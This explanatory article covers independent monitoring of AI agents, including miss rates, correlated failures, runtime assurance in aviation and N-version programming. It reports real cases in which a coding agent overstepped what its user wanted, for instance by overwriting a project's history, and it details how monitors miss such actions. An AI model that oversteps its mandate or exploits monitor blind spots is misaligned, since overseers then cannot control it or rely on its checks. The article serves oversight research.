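# Independent monitoring of AI agent outputs in regulated industries

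## What an independent monitor of an AI agent is

Independent monitoring of AI agents means having a second system, or a person, check what an AI agent produces. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can use tools to act, for example to make a payment or change a record. Banks, hospitals and other regulated firms increasingly let agents do work that employees used to do. The firms are still responsible for the results, so many of them use a monitor, often another AI model, to check the agent's work. The assurance a monitor adds depends on how often it misses the errors that particular agent makes, and this rate can differ considerably from its miss rate in testing.

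A bank might let an agent handle invoices for a business customer. When an invoice for €4,800 arrives by email, the agent reads it, looks up the supplier and finds the matching purchase order. Its outputs are a proposed payment, with an amount and an account number, and a short reply confirming it. Either can be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as an amount taken from the wrong line or an invoice the customer already paid last week.

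A monitor is the system or person that checks such an output and can pass it, stop it or refer it to someone. PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, a trade-press report of interviews, describes the usual division of labour, in which software acts within limits that people set and transactions outside those limits go back to employees. The Financial Stability Board, an international standard-setter, now wants firms to set risk-based criteria for when an agent must seek human approval, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

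A monitor's decision to refer an action to a person is hard to score. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five monitors that each answered allow, warn, block or review, where "review" refers the action to a person. A referred error is caught if a competent person reviews it, but it may not be if nobody does or if the reviewer approves it out of habit. Yang had no data on the reviewers and so scored everything twice, counting referred errors first as caught and then as missed. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on which method was used.

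A person who reviews an AI agent's output is also a monitor, with a miss rate and a cost. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database vendor MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks need evidence of where human intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. Vendors have reasons to want fewer manual checks, but his request for evidence is still fair.

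### Before the action and after it

A monitor can check an agent's action before or after it takes effect. Software developers use both arrangements with Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor, itself a language model, that checks actions before they run. File reads skip the check because they change nothing, and edits inside the project skip it because a developer can undo them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and operations outside the project go to the monitor. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to the user.

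A monitor can review a session after it ends, though this cannot prevent harm in that session. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic used a model to grade the severity of harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Zero meant a reversible action in the local workspace, seven meant something like deleting rows from a production database, and ten meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

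Whether the bank checks an output before it takes effect or afterwards depends on whether the bank can undo it. A payment to a fraudster's account may be gone within minutes, so the bank has to check it before sending it. A clumsy sentence in a reply can wait for a weekly sample. Later review can also use evidence that wasn't available earlier, such as a supplier's complaint or accounts that failed to reconcile. Without that evidence, the bank has little means of finding out how good its earlier check was.

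Writers in this field use terms loosely. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026; NIST AI 800-4), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, defines monitoring as any type of measurement of an AI system once it is in operation. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The definition is broad enough to cover both checking a proposed payment and counting server outages. The report draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers, and it calls best practices, validated methods and common terminology "nascent". Workshop participants were still asking who should do the monitoring and how it differs from an audit. Authors also use different names for the same thing, such as "gate" (Yang) and "classifier" (Anthropic).

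### Independence of organisation, design and evidence

In financial auditing, independence concerns the auditor's personal and financial ties to the company being audited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to audits of the leading AI developers. It calls for auditors to disclose financial relationships, for developers to be prevented from shopping for a friendly auditor, and for staff to observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditors and developers. The organisational independence of the bank's monitor depends on who builds it, who tests it and who can overrule it. If the team that runs the agent can make the monitor less strict whenever it holds up too many payments, the monitor has little independence in practice.

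Independence of design concerns the model, the code and the rules. The monitor may be an LLM judge, which is a large language model that assesses another system's output. It may also be a rule layer, which applies fixed, written rules without a language model, for example "stop any payment whose account number differs from the supplier record". An LLM judge can belong to the same model family as the agent, meaning they share a developer, a base model or much of their training. Both may then misread an invoice in the same way, and language models share errors to a measurable degree. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two or more components fail for one shared reason.

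Independence of evidence is about the source, meaning the record the monitor checks an output against. In the bank's case, the source could be the invoice, the purchase order or the supplier's entry in the customer's files.

A bank can have any one of these without the others. If it hires an outside firm to run the monitor and the firm builds it on the agent's own model, the contract is at arm's length, but the agent and monitor still share the same misreadings. If the bank instead writes a rule layer that compares account numbers, no language model is involved. But if a fraudster has altered the supplier record, the agent copies the false number from that record and the rule confirms it against the same record. A callback to the supplier on a known telephone number would expose the fraud. It would not catch an invoice for goods that never arrived if the agent and monitor both misread the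 delivery note, and it offers no protection against a manager who can switch it off.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade independence along three similar lines but draw one boundary differently. Their evidence grade measures whether somebody could have altered a record without detection. They place a data path shared by the agent and the auditor under their grade for common components, together with the model and the toolchain. They point out that even a checker made only of rules inherits the faults of the connector through which it reads. If that connector cuts off long invoices at a size limit, the checker gets the same truncated invoice as the agent, even when the record is tamper-proof.

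Ghanem and Al-Bander also model the trade-off between the different kinds of independence, for a company whose agent matches invoices to orders and deliveries. In their model, an audit surfaces a fault that the agent missed only if the auditor both catches and reports it. An external firm that uses the agent's own model family reports 90% of what it catches but catches only 9.9% of the missed faults, so 8.9% come to light. An in-house team reports only 60% of what it catches, but with a different design and tamper-evident records it catches 85.9% of the harder faults, so 51.6% of those come to light. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs rather than measuring them, and they concede that the magnitudes depend on those choices. Under a less generous assumption about the different design, the in-house figure falls to 30.6%. The in-house team still does better in the model, because the external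 firm catches too few faults for its higher reporting rate to make up the difference.

Claude Code's monitor is only partly independent. Anthropic builds both the agent and the monitor, and both run on its Claude models, so there is little independence of organisation or design. However, Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the results of its tools from what the monitor reads, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so that the agent's justifications cannot influence the monitor's decision. Anthropic reports that putting the removed text back made the monitor worse on its test of real errors. But without that text, the monitor cannot check some of the agent's actions. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent moves to delete a job with a particular number, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked that number up or made it up.

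### The errors that get through

A monitor's miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that it lets through. Its conditional miss rate is the share of *this particular agent's* wrong outputs that it lets through. The second of these decides what reaches the customer:

**errors that get through = agent's error rate × conditional miss rate**

Suppose the bank's agent gets 2% of its payments wrong, and the monitor missed 10% of the errors in its own test. In 10,000 payments, the agent makes 200 errors. If the monitor also misses 10% of these, 20 wrong payments go out. If it misses 40% of them, 80 go out, which is four times as many as the bank planned for, even though the agent's error rate and the monitor's test result are the same.

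The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. The mistake is to use the test figure in place of the conditional probability. When several checks run in a row, the same reasoning applies to joint misses, which are wrong outputs that every check lets through.

How much do agent and monitor need to have in common for 10% to become 40%? Less than one might guess. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the standard expression for two correlated failures:

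P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ is the agent's failure rate, p₂ is the monitor's, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If every payment contains a trap, and the agent falls into 2% of the traps while the monitor would overlook 10% of them, then at ρ = 0 both fail on 0.2% of payments. The square root is 0.042, so a correlation of about 0.14 adds 0.6 percentage points and produces the 0.8% above. Even this small correlation quadruples the rate of shared failures, because the agent's errors are so rare that the rate starts at only 0.2%.

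The two authors assume a much stronger correlation when the auditor comes from the agent's own model family, with nine tenths of the auditor's misses sharing a cause with the agent's. An auditor that misses 10% of faults overall would then miss about 90% of the faults the agent missed. For a different vendor's model, the figure is about 49%, based on a shared-cause fraction they infer from a study of language-model judges.

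### What a separate evaluation measures

A monitor counts as separately evaluated when people who did not build the agent test the monitor on its own, against known correct answers. The test yields a miss rate and a false alarm rate for the cases in the test set. It is useful because it identifies poor monitors and is not graded by people with a stake in the result. But it cannot by itself provide the conditional miss rate unless the errors in the test are the agent's own or closely resemble them.

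The errors used in testing are often planted. *REGATTA* (2026), a framework for testing agents in banks, insurers and hospitals, contains 25 such faults, five for each of five combinations of industry and jurisdiction. For each fault, it includes the correct behaviour and a way to detect the fault. The method comes from software engineering, where testers insert known defects into a program and count how many the tests expose. Planting a fault makes the right answer certain, but somebody has to think of the fault first, and the errors that both an agent and its monitor miss probably include some that nobody thought of.

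Anthropic's figures give an idea of how large the gap can be. The Claude Code monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of a system, but 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets also differ in the type of error, and with only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also ran the test itself, though it calls the 17% "the honest number". In most of the misses, the monitor identified the danger correctly but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the monitor, like the agent, took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

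A rule layer's measured miss rate can also depend on the test set. Yang's rule layer missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in a collection that had been used to find and fill gaps in the rules. It missed 52.9% in another collection, which covered cloud systems and other areas the rules did not target. A buyer who saw only the first figure would not have known how much worse the layer performed on the second collection.

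To measure the conditional miss rate directly, the bank has to collect this agent's real errors and count how many the monitor passed. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the bank must verify about 5,000 outputs to find 100 errors, and 100 errors are only enough to estimate a 40% miss rate to within about ten percentage points either way. The sample must also include payments that the monitor passed, because the stopped payments contain no misses. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The set excludes errors that nobody noticed, so the real miss rate may well be higher than 17%.

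Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable correct answers among the main barriers to monitoring, because after deployment these answers often come late, are expensive to obtain or never come. For example, a supplier will write within days if it is paid too little but may keep quiet if it is paid too much.

Any figure the bank does obtain soon goes out of date. A conditional miss rate describes the agent and the monitor together, so a new version of the agent can change it even if the monitor stays the same. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit finding should state its assumptions and lapse when these no longer hold.

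### False alarms

Any result for a monitor needs to include both the share of errors it misses and its false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs it stops or refers. A monitor that stopped every payment would miss no errors, but it would also stop every correct payment.

When errors are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is decent. In the same example of 10,000 payments, 200 are wrong. The monitor catches 180 of these but also flags 5% of the 9,800 correct payments, which adds 490 false alarms. As a result, 73% of its 670 alarms are false. If the bank improves the agent until it is wrong on only 0.2% of payments, the same monitor raises 18 true alarms and 499 false ones, so about 97% of its alarms are false.

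Lowering the false alarm rate usually means missing more errors. Anthropic's monitor has two stages, a fast filter that leans towards blocking and a slower check of what the filter flags. The filter alone raised false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real errors. With the second stage, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. If, for illustration, the same rates applied to the bank's payments, the filter alone would raise 833 false alarms and miss 13 errors, while both stages together would raise 39 false alarms and miss 34 errors. Which is better depends on how much a delayed payment costs compared with a wrong one, and on who handles the alarms.

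That last point also affects the miss rate. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users to approve each command, and they approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic describes users who, over time, stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. An employee at the bank who approved all 670 referrals unread would be right 73% of the time, often enough to keep the habit going. If the employee approves half of the 180 real errors among them, those 90 errors and the 20 that the monitor passed all reach the customer's account. That is 110 of the agent's 200 errors, so the conditional miss rate of monitor and employee together is 55%.

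## An aircraft taxiing system with a simple monitor over a neural network

Aircraft engineers can use software that they cannot fully verify by running it beside a second, much simpler program that can take control before the aircraft gets into danger. They call this runtime assurance. In 2020 Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace and his colleagues demonstrated it on an aircraft that used a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway. The method is relevant to AI agents because engineers may be able to prove that the simple program is correct, and a monitor that never misses has a conditional miss rate of zero, whichever agent it checks.

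Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers normally have to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. They test it against the requirements, then look for code that the tests never ran, which could contain unintended behaviour. Cofer (2020), in *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, explains that this fails for a neural network because developers can't trace its code to a requirement, and knowing which code the tests ran gives no assurance about what the network will do with an unfamiliar image.

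### The parts of a runtime assurance system

The complex program, such as the neural network and its steering controller, sends commands while a monitor checks the aircraft's state against a boundary. As long as the aircraft stays inside the boundary, a switch passes the commands on. If the aircraft crosses it, the switch disconnects the complex program and connects a simple fallback, such as braking to a halt. Engineers thoroughly verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and the aircraft's safety then depends on those three.

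The threshold has to be set short of the point of real danger, so that the fallback has time and room to work. Designers also have to prevent the system from switching repeatedly between the two controllers when the aircraft stays near the threshold.

The idea dates from 1998, when Seto and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture. The computer scientist Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha also examined the alternative of splitting the same development budget among several different versions of a program. According to Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's paper of that name, splitting the budget can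 raise or lower reliability depending on the architecture, and a simple and reliable core matters more than the amount of diversity.

Aircraft already worked this way to some extent. Sha (2008) describes a flight guidance system that is too complex to be certified above Level C, the third-highest level of assurance, but steers an autopilot certified to Level A, the highest.

The standards body ASTM published the idea as an industry standard, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, covers any function that has not gone through accepted aerospace design assurance, including machine learning and off-the-shelf parts. ASTM wrote the standard mainly for unmanned aircraft and warns that the architecture will not fit every use.

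*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues from the standard's drafting group, explains the main rules. The monitor, switch and fallback must meet the assurance level required for the complex program's job, so a monitor built to a lower level cannot guard a safety-critical function. They may not use unverified data until a separate component has checked it for consistency. The monitor may watch only the aircraft, without looking into the complex program. One aim of the revision was to let developers upgrade the complex program after certification with as little recertification as possible. A bank whose supplier replaces the model behind its agent several times a year would want the same.

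The standard also requires a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe in every situation in which the complex program will operate. If either is missing for a situation, the developer must build it or forbid the complex program from operating in that situation.

A cargo drone project at the German Aerospace Center uses a blunt fallback. If the drone leaves its safe region, the system ends the flight. The edge of that region is a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map to keep the drone away from populated areas.

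### What Cofer's team built and tested

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes TaxiNet, a neural network that Boeing supplied to researchers at Berkeley. From the images of a camera on the right wing, TaxiNet estimates a taxiing aircraft's cross-track error, which is its distance to the left or right of the centreline, and its heading error, which is the angle between its direction and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Such networks are too large for anyone to verify by reading them. The one in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) had about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

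Cofer's team built its demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the project's page on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. Four monitors ran alongside the network.

| Monitor | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the GPS velocity signal to estimate cross-track error | Preferred estimate |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline in the image with conventional edge and pattern detection | Takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate; also resets the GPS position |
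| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | Takes over if both of the above are unavailable; starts from their best estimate |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the network's training data | Helps decide when to resume after slowing or halting |

A selector continually picks the position estimate with the highest confidence and passes it to a contingency manager, which commands normal speed, slow or halt. The team generated both components and a proof of their correctness from formal specifications.

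The aircraft's current position or its predicted stopping point can trigger either intervention, with halt reserved for the more serious deviation. Suppose the aircraft is 0.5 metres off the line, points 3 degrees away from it and moves at 10 metres per second. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared without changing direction, it needs 25 metres to stop and drifts another 1.3 metres sideways. It stops 1.8 metres off the line, beyond Boeing's 1.5-metre limit. At half the speed, it needs only a quarter of the distance and stops about 0.8 metres off the line. Slowing down is therefore useful in itself, and it also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' confidence to rise, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

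To test the system, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and then steered the aircraft at four in the afternoon. Cofer showed it first without the monitors and then with them, when they intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Another network was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. The predicted cross-track error triggered the slow and halt commands in time.

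This is a demonstration with planted defects, and Cofer reports neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate. Planted defects are less of a weakness here than in the tests of the previous section, because the GPS monitor measures the aircraft's position, and detecting a mistake this way hardly depends on what caused it. An unforeseen defect would still push the aircraft off the line before it did any harm.

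Some of the monitors are more independent of the network than others. The computer vision monitor uses different algorithms from the network but processes images of the same scene, so glare or a misleading old paint line could cause errors in both. The vision monitor's estimate also resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from one of the other two. A visual error could therefore spread to the GPS and inertial monitors, even though they don't use images.

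Cofer raises a more general doubt about whether engineers can always find a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. His team chose collision avoidance for its next demonstration. There the monitor must judge whether two aircraft will stay far enough apart, and that judgement depends on assumptions about what the other aircraft will do. Engineers could instead learn the monitor from data. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa et al., 2026) describes this approach for simulated driving and reports better safety and performance than with monitors that ignore context. But engineers would again have to estimate the monitor's miss rate, and they would lose the advantage of a simple, provable check.

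The approach has been tested in flight. Ancel (2024) describes NASA tests in which small drones carried a safety system that ran independently of their unverified autopilot. Logan (2025) reports that the defence company Shield AI is developing a system with several monitors to the 2021 standard. Approval for learned taxiing systems is less settled. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that Boeing has demonstrated one on a Cessna Caravan in a joint project with the European Union's aviation regulator to work out what the requirements should be.

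### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, quantify how much safety a simple, verified monitor adds to systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. The question came out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that the software was free of faults. It was instead required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, which are occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so an engineer might reasonably claim that it has no design faults.

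Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. The claim could be wrong, so they give it a probability of being wrong. Their result is:

**P(both channels fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B**

Here p_A is the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. If p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is one in 100, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

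This looks like the multiplication of failure rates that engineers are warned against. If two complex channels each fail on one demand in 1,000, multiplying the rates implies that both fail together on one in a million. That is correct only if the demands that defeat one channel are no harder than usual for the other. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each channel fails independently on a tenth of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each channel still fails on one demand in 1,000, but both fail together on one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the product. Experiments with separately written programs have found shared failures of this sort.

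Imperfection behaves differently because it does not vary from one demand to the next. The simple channel either contains a fault or it doesn't, however hard the demand. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Suppose 100 simple channels come from the same development process, one of them is faulty, and each is paired with a copy of the complex channel for a million demands. Each complex channel fails 1,000 times. The 99 sound channels catch all the failures in their pairs, so the only joint failures are the 1,000 in the faulty channel's pair. That is 1,000 in 100 million demands, or one in 100,000, and the total is the same however the hard demands cluster.

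A power station has only one such channel. If that channel is sound, the two never fail together, but if it is faulty, it may add no protection. The figure of one in 100,000 averages over these possibilities, so it measures how much to trust the system before anyone knows whether the channel is sound.

The same reasoning limits the conditional miss rate. If the probability that the monitor is imperfect is 1%, its expected conditional miss rate is at most 1%, because a perfect monitor misses none of the failures it is meant to catch and an imperfect one can at worst miss all of them. This limit holds for any complex channel, including a new version that fails on quite different demands, provided the monitor and the channel share no other cause of failure.

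### An assessor's doubts about both channels

Nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly, so an assessor has to judge each one, and the two judgements can depend on each other. For example, if the complex channel fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust the simple channel less as well.

For example, an assessor might think the developers are equally likely to be good or poor. With good developers, p_A would be 0.0002 and p_B 0.002. With poor ones, they would be 0.0018 and 0.018. The averages are the 0.001 and 0.01 used above, and their product is 1 in 100,000. But the average of the two products is 1.64 in 100,000, because the poor developers account for nearly all the risk.

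Littlewood and Rushby account for this by including a probability C that both channels share a fault, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. They assume the system is certain to fail if such a fault exists. The bound then becomes approximately C + p_A × p_B. They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the earlier result to about two in 100,000.

C soon dominates the bound as the channels improve. If better engineering reduces both p_A and p_B to one in 10,000, their product falls a thousandfold to one in 100 million, but the bound only halves. Further work on either channel would then barely lower the bound, so the assessor should look at what the two channels have in common.

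*Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) develops an alternative that does not assume independent beliefs. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that p_B is too, can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million. The method multiplies the two bounds and adds the two doubts, here 5% and 10%. This gives the assessor a level of confidence in a bound, but not a single failure probability for the system.

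For a monitor on a continuously operating system, like the taxiing aircraft, Littlewood and Rushby replace C with a rate for failures in shared mechanisms such as sensors. Suppose the complex channel fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect. The combined system would then fail at most once in a million hours. If a faulty shared sensor also causes both to fail once in 100,000 hours, that limit rises to 11 failures in a million hours.

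An incident in February 2005 shows how a monitor can come to share a fault with the system it checks. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one that the system judged healthier could not send its commands. A separate device measured fuel levels and could warn the crew, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to prevent false alarms. The warning therefore depended on the same faulty judgement of health as the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby argue that monitoring how fuel was distributed among the tanks would have raised the alarm much earlier, with little risk of false alarms.

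### False activations

A false alarm can be dangerous in itself if it triggers an automatic response.

In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had triggered an automatic reset after receiving roll rates above 40 degrees per second. The roll rates were real, but the monitor's designers had considered such values physically implausible and taken them as a sign of a faulty data connection. A proof of correctness would not have helped, because the monitor met its specification and the error was in the choice of what to monitor.

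Littlewood and Rushby therefore assess the probability of imperfection separately for missed failures and for false activations. For missed failures, a probability of one in 1,000 is very useful, since it cuts the rate of undetected failures by a factor of up to 1,000. For false activations, they suggest that about one in a million may be necessary if the consequences are serious. Developers can relax this requirement if extensive testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would rarely activate by mistake. They can also make the response milder. A mistaken fuel warning that sends the pilots to a checklist does little harm compared with the harm a mistaken reset can do by blanking the displays.

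For a bank, holding one supplier's invoice until the afternoon is like the fuel warning, while freezing all of a customer's payments on the day salaries are due is more like the reset. A bank could use the same well-verified rule to trigger either action, but it would need much stronger evidence that the rule won't activate falsely before using it to freeze payments.

### Payment limits and LLM judges

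The best candidate for a bank monitor that might be perfect is a short payment limit, such as "stop any payment above €10,000 and any payment that takes the day's total above €50,000". It closely resembles the enforcers that de Niza, Andersson and Moreno describe, which are small components that check each output of a system too complex to verify. Such a limit takes few lines of code, and a developer can state precisely what it should do and prove that the code does it. The proof has to cover awkward cases, such as foreign currencies or two payments that arrive at the same moment and are each checked against the old total. The limit must also check the instruction that the payment system will execute. If it checks a summary written by the agent instead, a wrong amount in the summary can let a prohibited payment through even when the rule is perfect.

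Even then, the guarantee covers only payments that break the limit. Suppose that 8 of the 200 errors in the earlier example of 10,000 payments break it. If the limit has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bank can expect it to miss fewer than 0.1 of those 8. The other 192 wrong payments are below the limit and go through, so the conditional miss rate of this nearly perfect monitor is about 96% across all of the agent's errors. The monitor may still be worth having, because the 8 errors it stops are probably among the most expensive, but the bank needs another way to catch the rest.

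An LLM judge could look for many more kinds of error, but the bank can't use the judge's miss rate as p_B in the formula. The miss rate is the share of errors the judge fails to catch, while p_B is the probability that a channel has any fault at all. Suppose the agent is wrong on 2% of payments and the judge missed 10% of errors in a test. Multiplying these rates gives 0.2%, but a judge that missed even one error is certainly imperfect, so its p_B is 1. The bound is therefore 2% × 1, which is the agent's error rate without a judge. Even for simple channels, Littlewood and Rushby hold that one failure in the final tests destroys the claim of perfection and that the developers have to replace the channel.

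The judge may well catch most of the errors, but the argument requires a monitor that could plausibly be perfect. A higher test score wouldn't make the judge qualify, because a judge that missed one error in 10,000 would still be imperfect. A rule layer with known gaps doesn't qualify either, since a claim of perfection is plausible only for a property that somebody can state exactly and check completely.

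The taxiing monitor compares a distance with a limit in metres. Many agent outputs can't be checked this way, because no comparable number separates a fair reply to a complaint from a misleading one, or an adequate summary of a patient's history from one that omits an important allergy. A developer can check parts of these outputs, such as whether a reply contains another customer's account number, but most of their possible errors fall outside any rule precise enough to prove.

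A safe fallback may also be missing. An aircraft on the ground can usually stop, although Cofer's team tried to avoid needless stops on the runway. A bank can hold most invoices for a few hours, but a late payment to a clearing house may be a default. In a hospital, withholding an agent's recommendation is safe only if a clinician is available to decide without it. F3269 allows a person to serve as the fallback, and one of its examples uses the pilot as a second backup behind an automatic one. A person taking over from an agent needs enough time and information, which an employee with 670 referrals to approve may not have.

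Under the coverage rule, the bank's agent could pay an invoice on its own only if a monitor can detect the errors that matter and holding the payment does no serious harm. For other invoices, the agent could draft the payment, and an employee would check it against the order and the delivery note before sending it.

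## Twenty-seven separately written programs that failed together

Where no rule is precise enough to prove, a firm can have a second system do the same work as the first and compare the results. Engineers tried this with conventional software decades before AI agents existed. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. Every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. How much this helps depends on whether the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* and found that versions of the program they chose did not.

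### The launch decision

Each program decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It takes up to 100 points of simulated radar data and checks fifteen conditions, for example whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Other inputs determine which conditions count and how to combine them. The task came from an aerospace company. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in its specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it for theirs.

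Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, and they sent questions about the specification by email. Each student received fifteen worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out faults the programs had in common.

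Over five months in 1984, fifteen computers ran all 27 versions on one million random tests. A 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, supplied the correct answers. Each version had to produce 241 true-or-false results per test, and a single wrong result counted as failing that test. The tests represented unusual radar events, and the two authors estimated that a million of them corresponded to about twenty years of use.

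Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. The worst failed 9,656 tests, just under 1%. The average failure rate was 0.07%.

But two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times. If each version had kept its own failure rate and they had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 127. To check whether chance could explain the excess, the authors calculated

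z = (K − nP) / √( nP(1 − P) )

Here K is the number of tests on which at least two versions failed, n is the number of tests, and P is the probability that at least two versions fail on a given test if failures are independent. The result is the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level, and Knight and Leveson obtained 100.51. On two of the tests, eight versions failed.

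Their table of failures shared between programs from the two universities also shows how well one program would have checked another, which testing each program on its own could not have revealed. Version 8 failed on 323 tests. Version 20 failed on fewer than 0.1% of all tests, but it failed on all 323 of those. Version 22, the least reliable of the 27, failed on only 36 of them, or 11%, and version 24 failed on none. Version 22 would therefore have been a much better check on version 8 than version 20, which had a tenth as many failures, though version 22 would also have raised many more false alarms.

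### The faults behind the shared failures

The 27 programs contained 45 identified faults, and by a preliminary count about half of these involved two or more programs. One task was to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. A program could do this by taking one point as the corner of an angle and measuring the angle to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One version failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every test that the second failed.

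Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the programs used limited precision, so borderline cases came out wrong. The four programs shared this misconception, but it rarely made them fail together. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, and more than one program failed on the same test only eight times.

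*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. The link between these faults was the calculation that the input required. Someone who only compared the source code of two versions for the same mistake would have missed them.

The faults found in only one program were often ordinary slips. One programmer typed the wrong index in a list of coordinates, and the program failed 1,297 times. Knight and Leveson hypothesize that compilers and tests may be better at removing such slips than at removing misconceptions that programmers share, so the faults left after testing are disproportionately shared. If they are right, a bank that corrects every error its tests reveal in its agent will be left with errors that a second system is more likely to repeat.

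Programmers with different backgrounds still made the same mistakes. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several mistakes that others also made.

### Objections from the proponents of N-version programming

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them in an irritated tone nearly five years after first presenting the experiment.

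Avizienis argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Kelly's programs had failed on 27% of inputs on average, although they concede that his inputs may have been unusually difficult. They also pointed out that nobody had run a controlled experiment showing that a better process reduces shared failures, which leaves Avizienis's claim untested.

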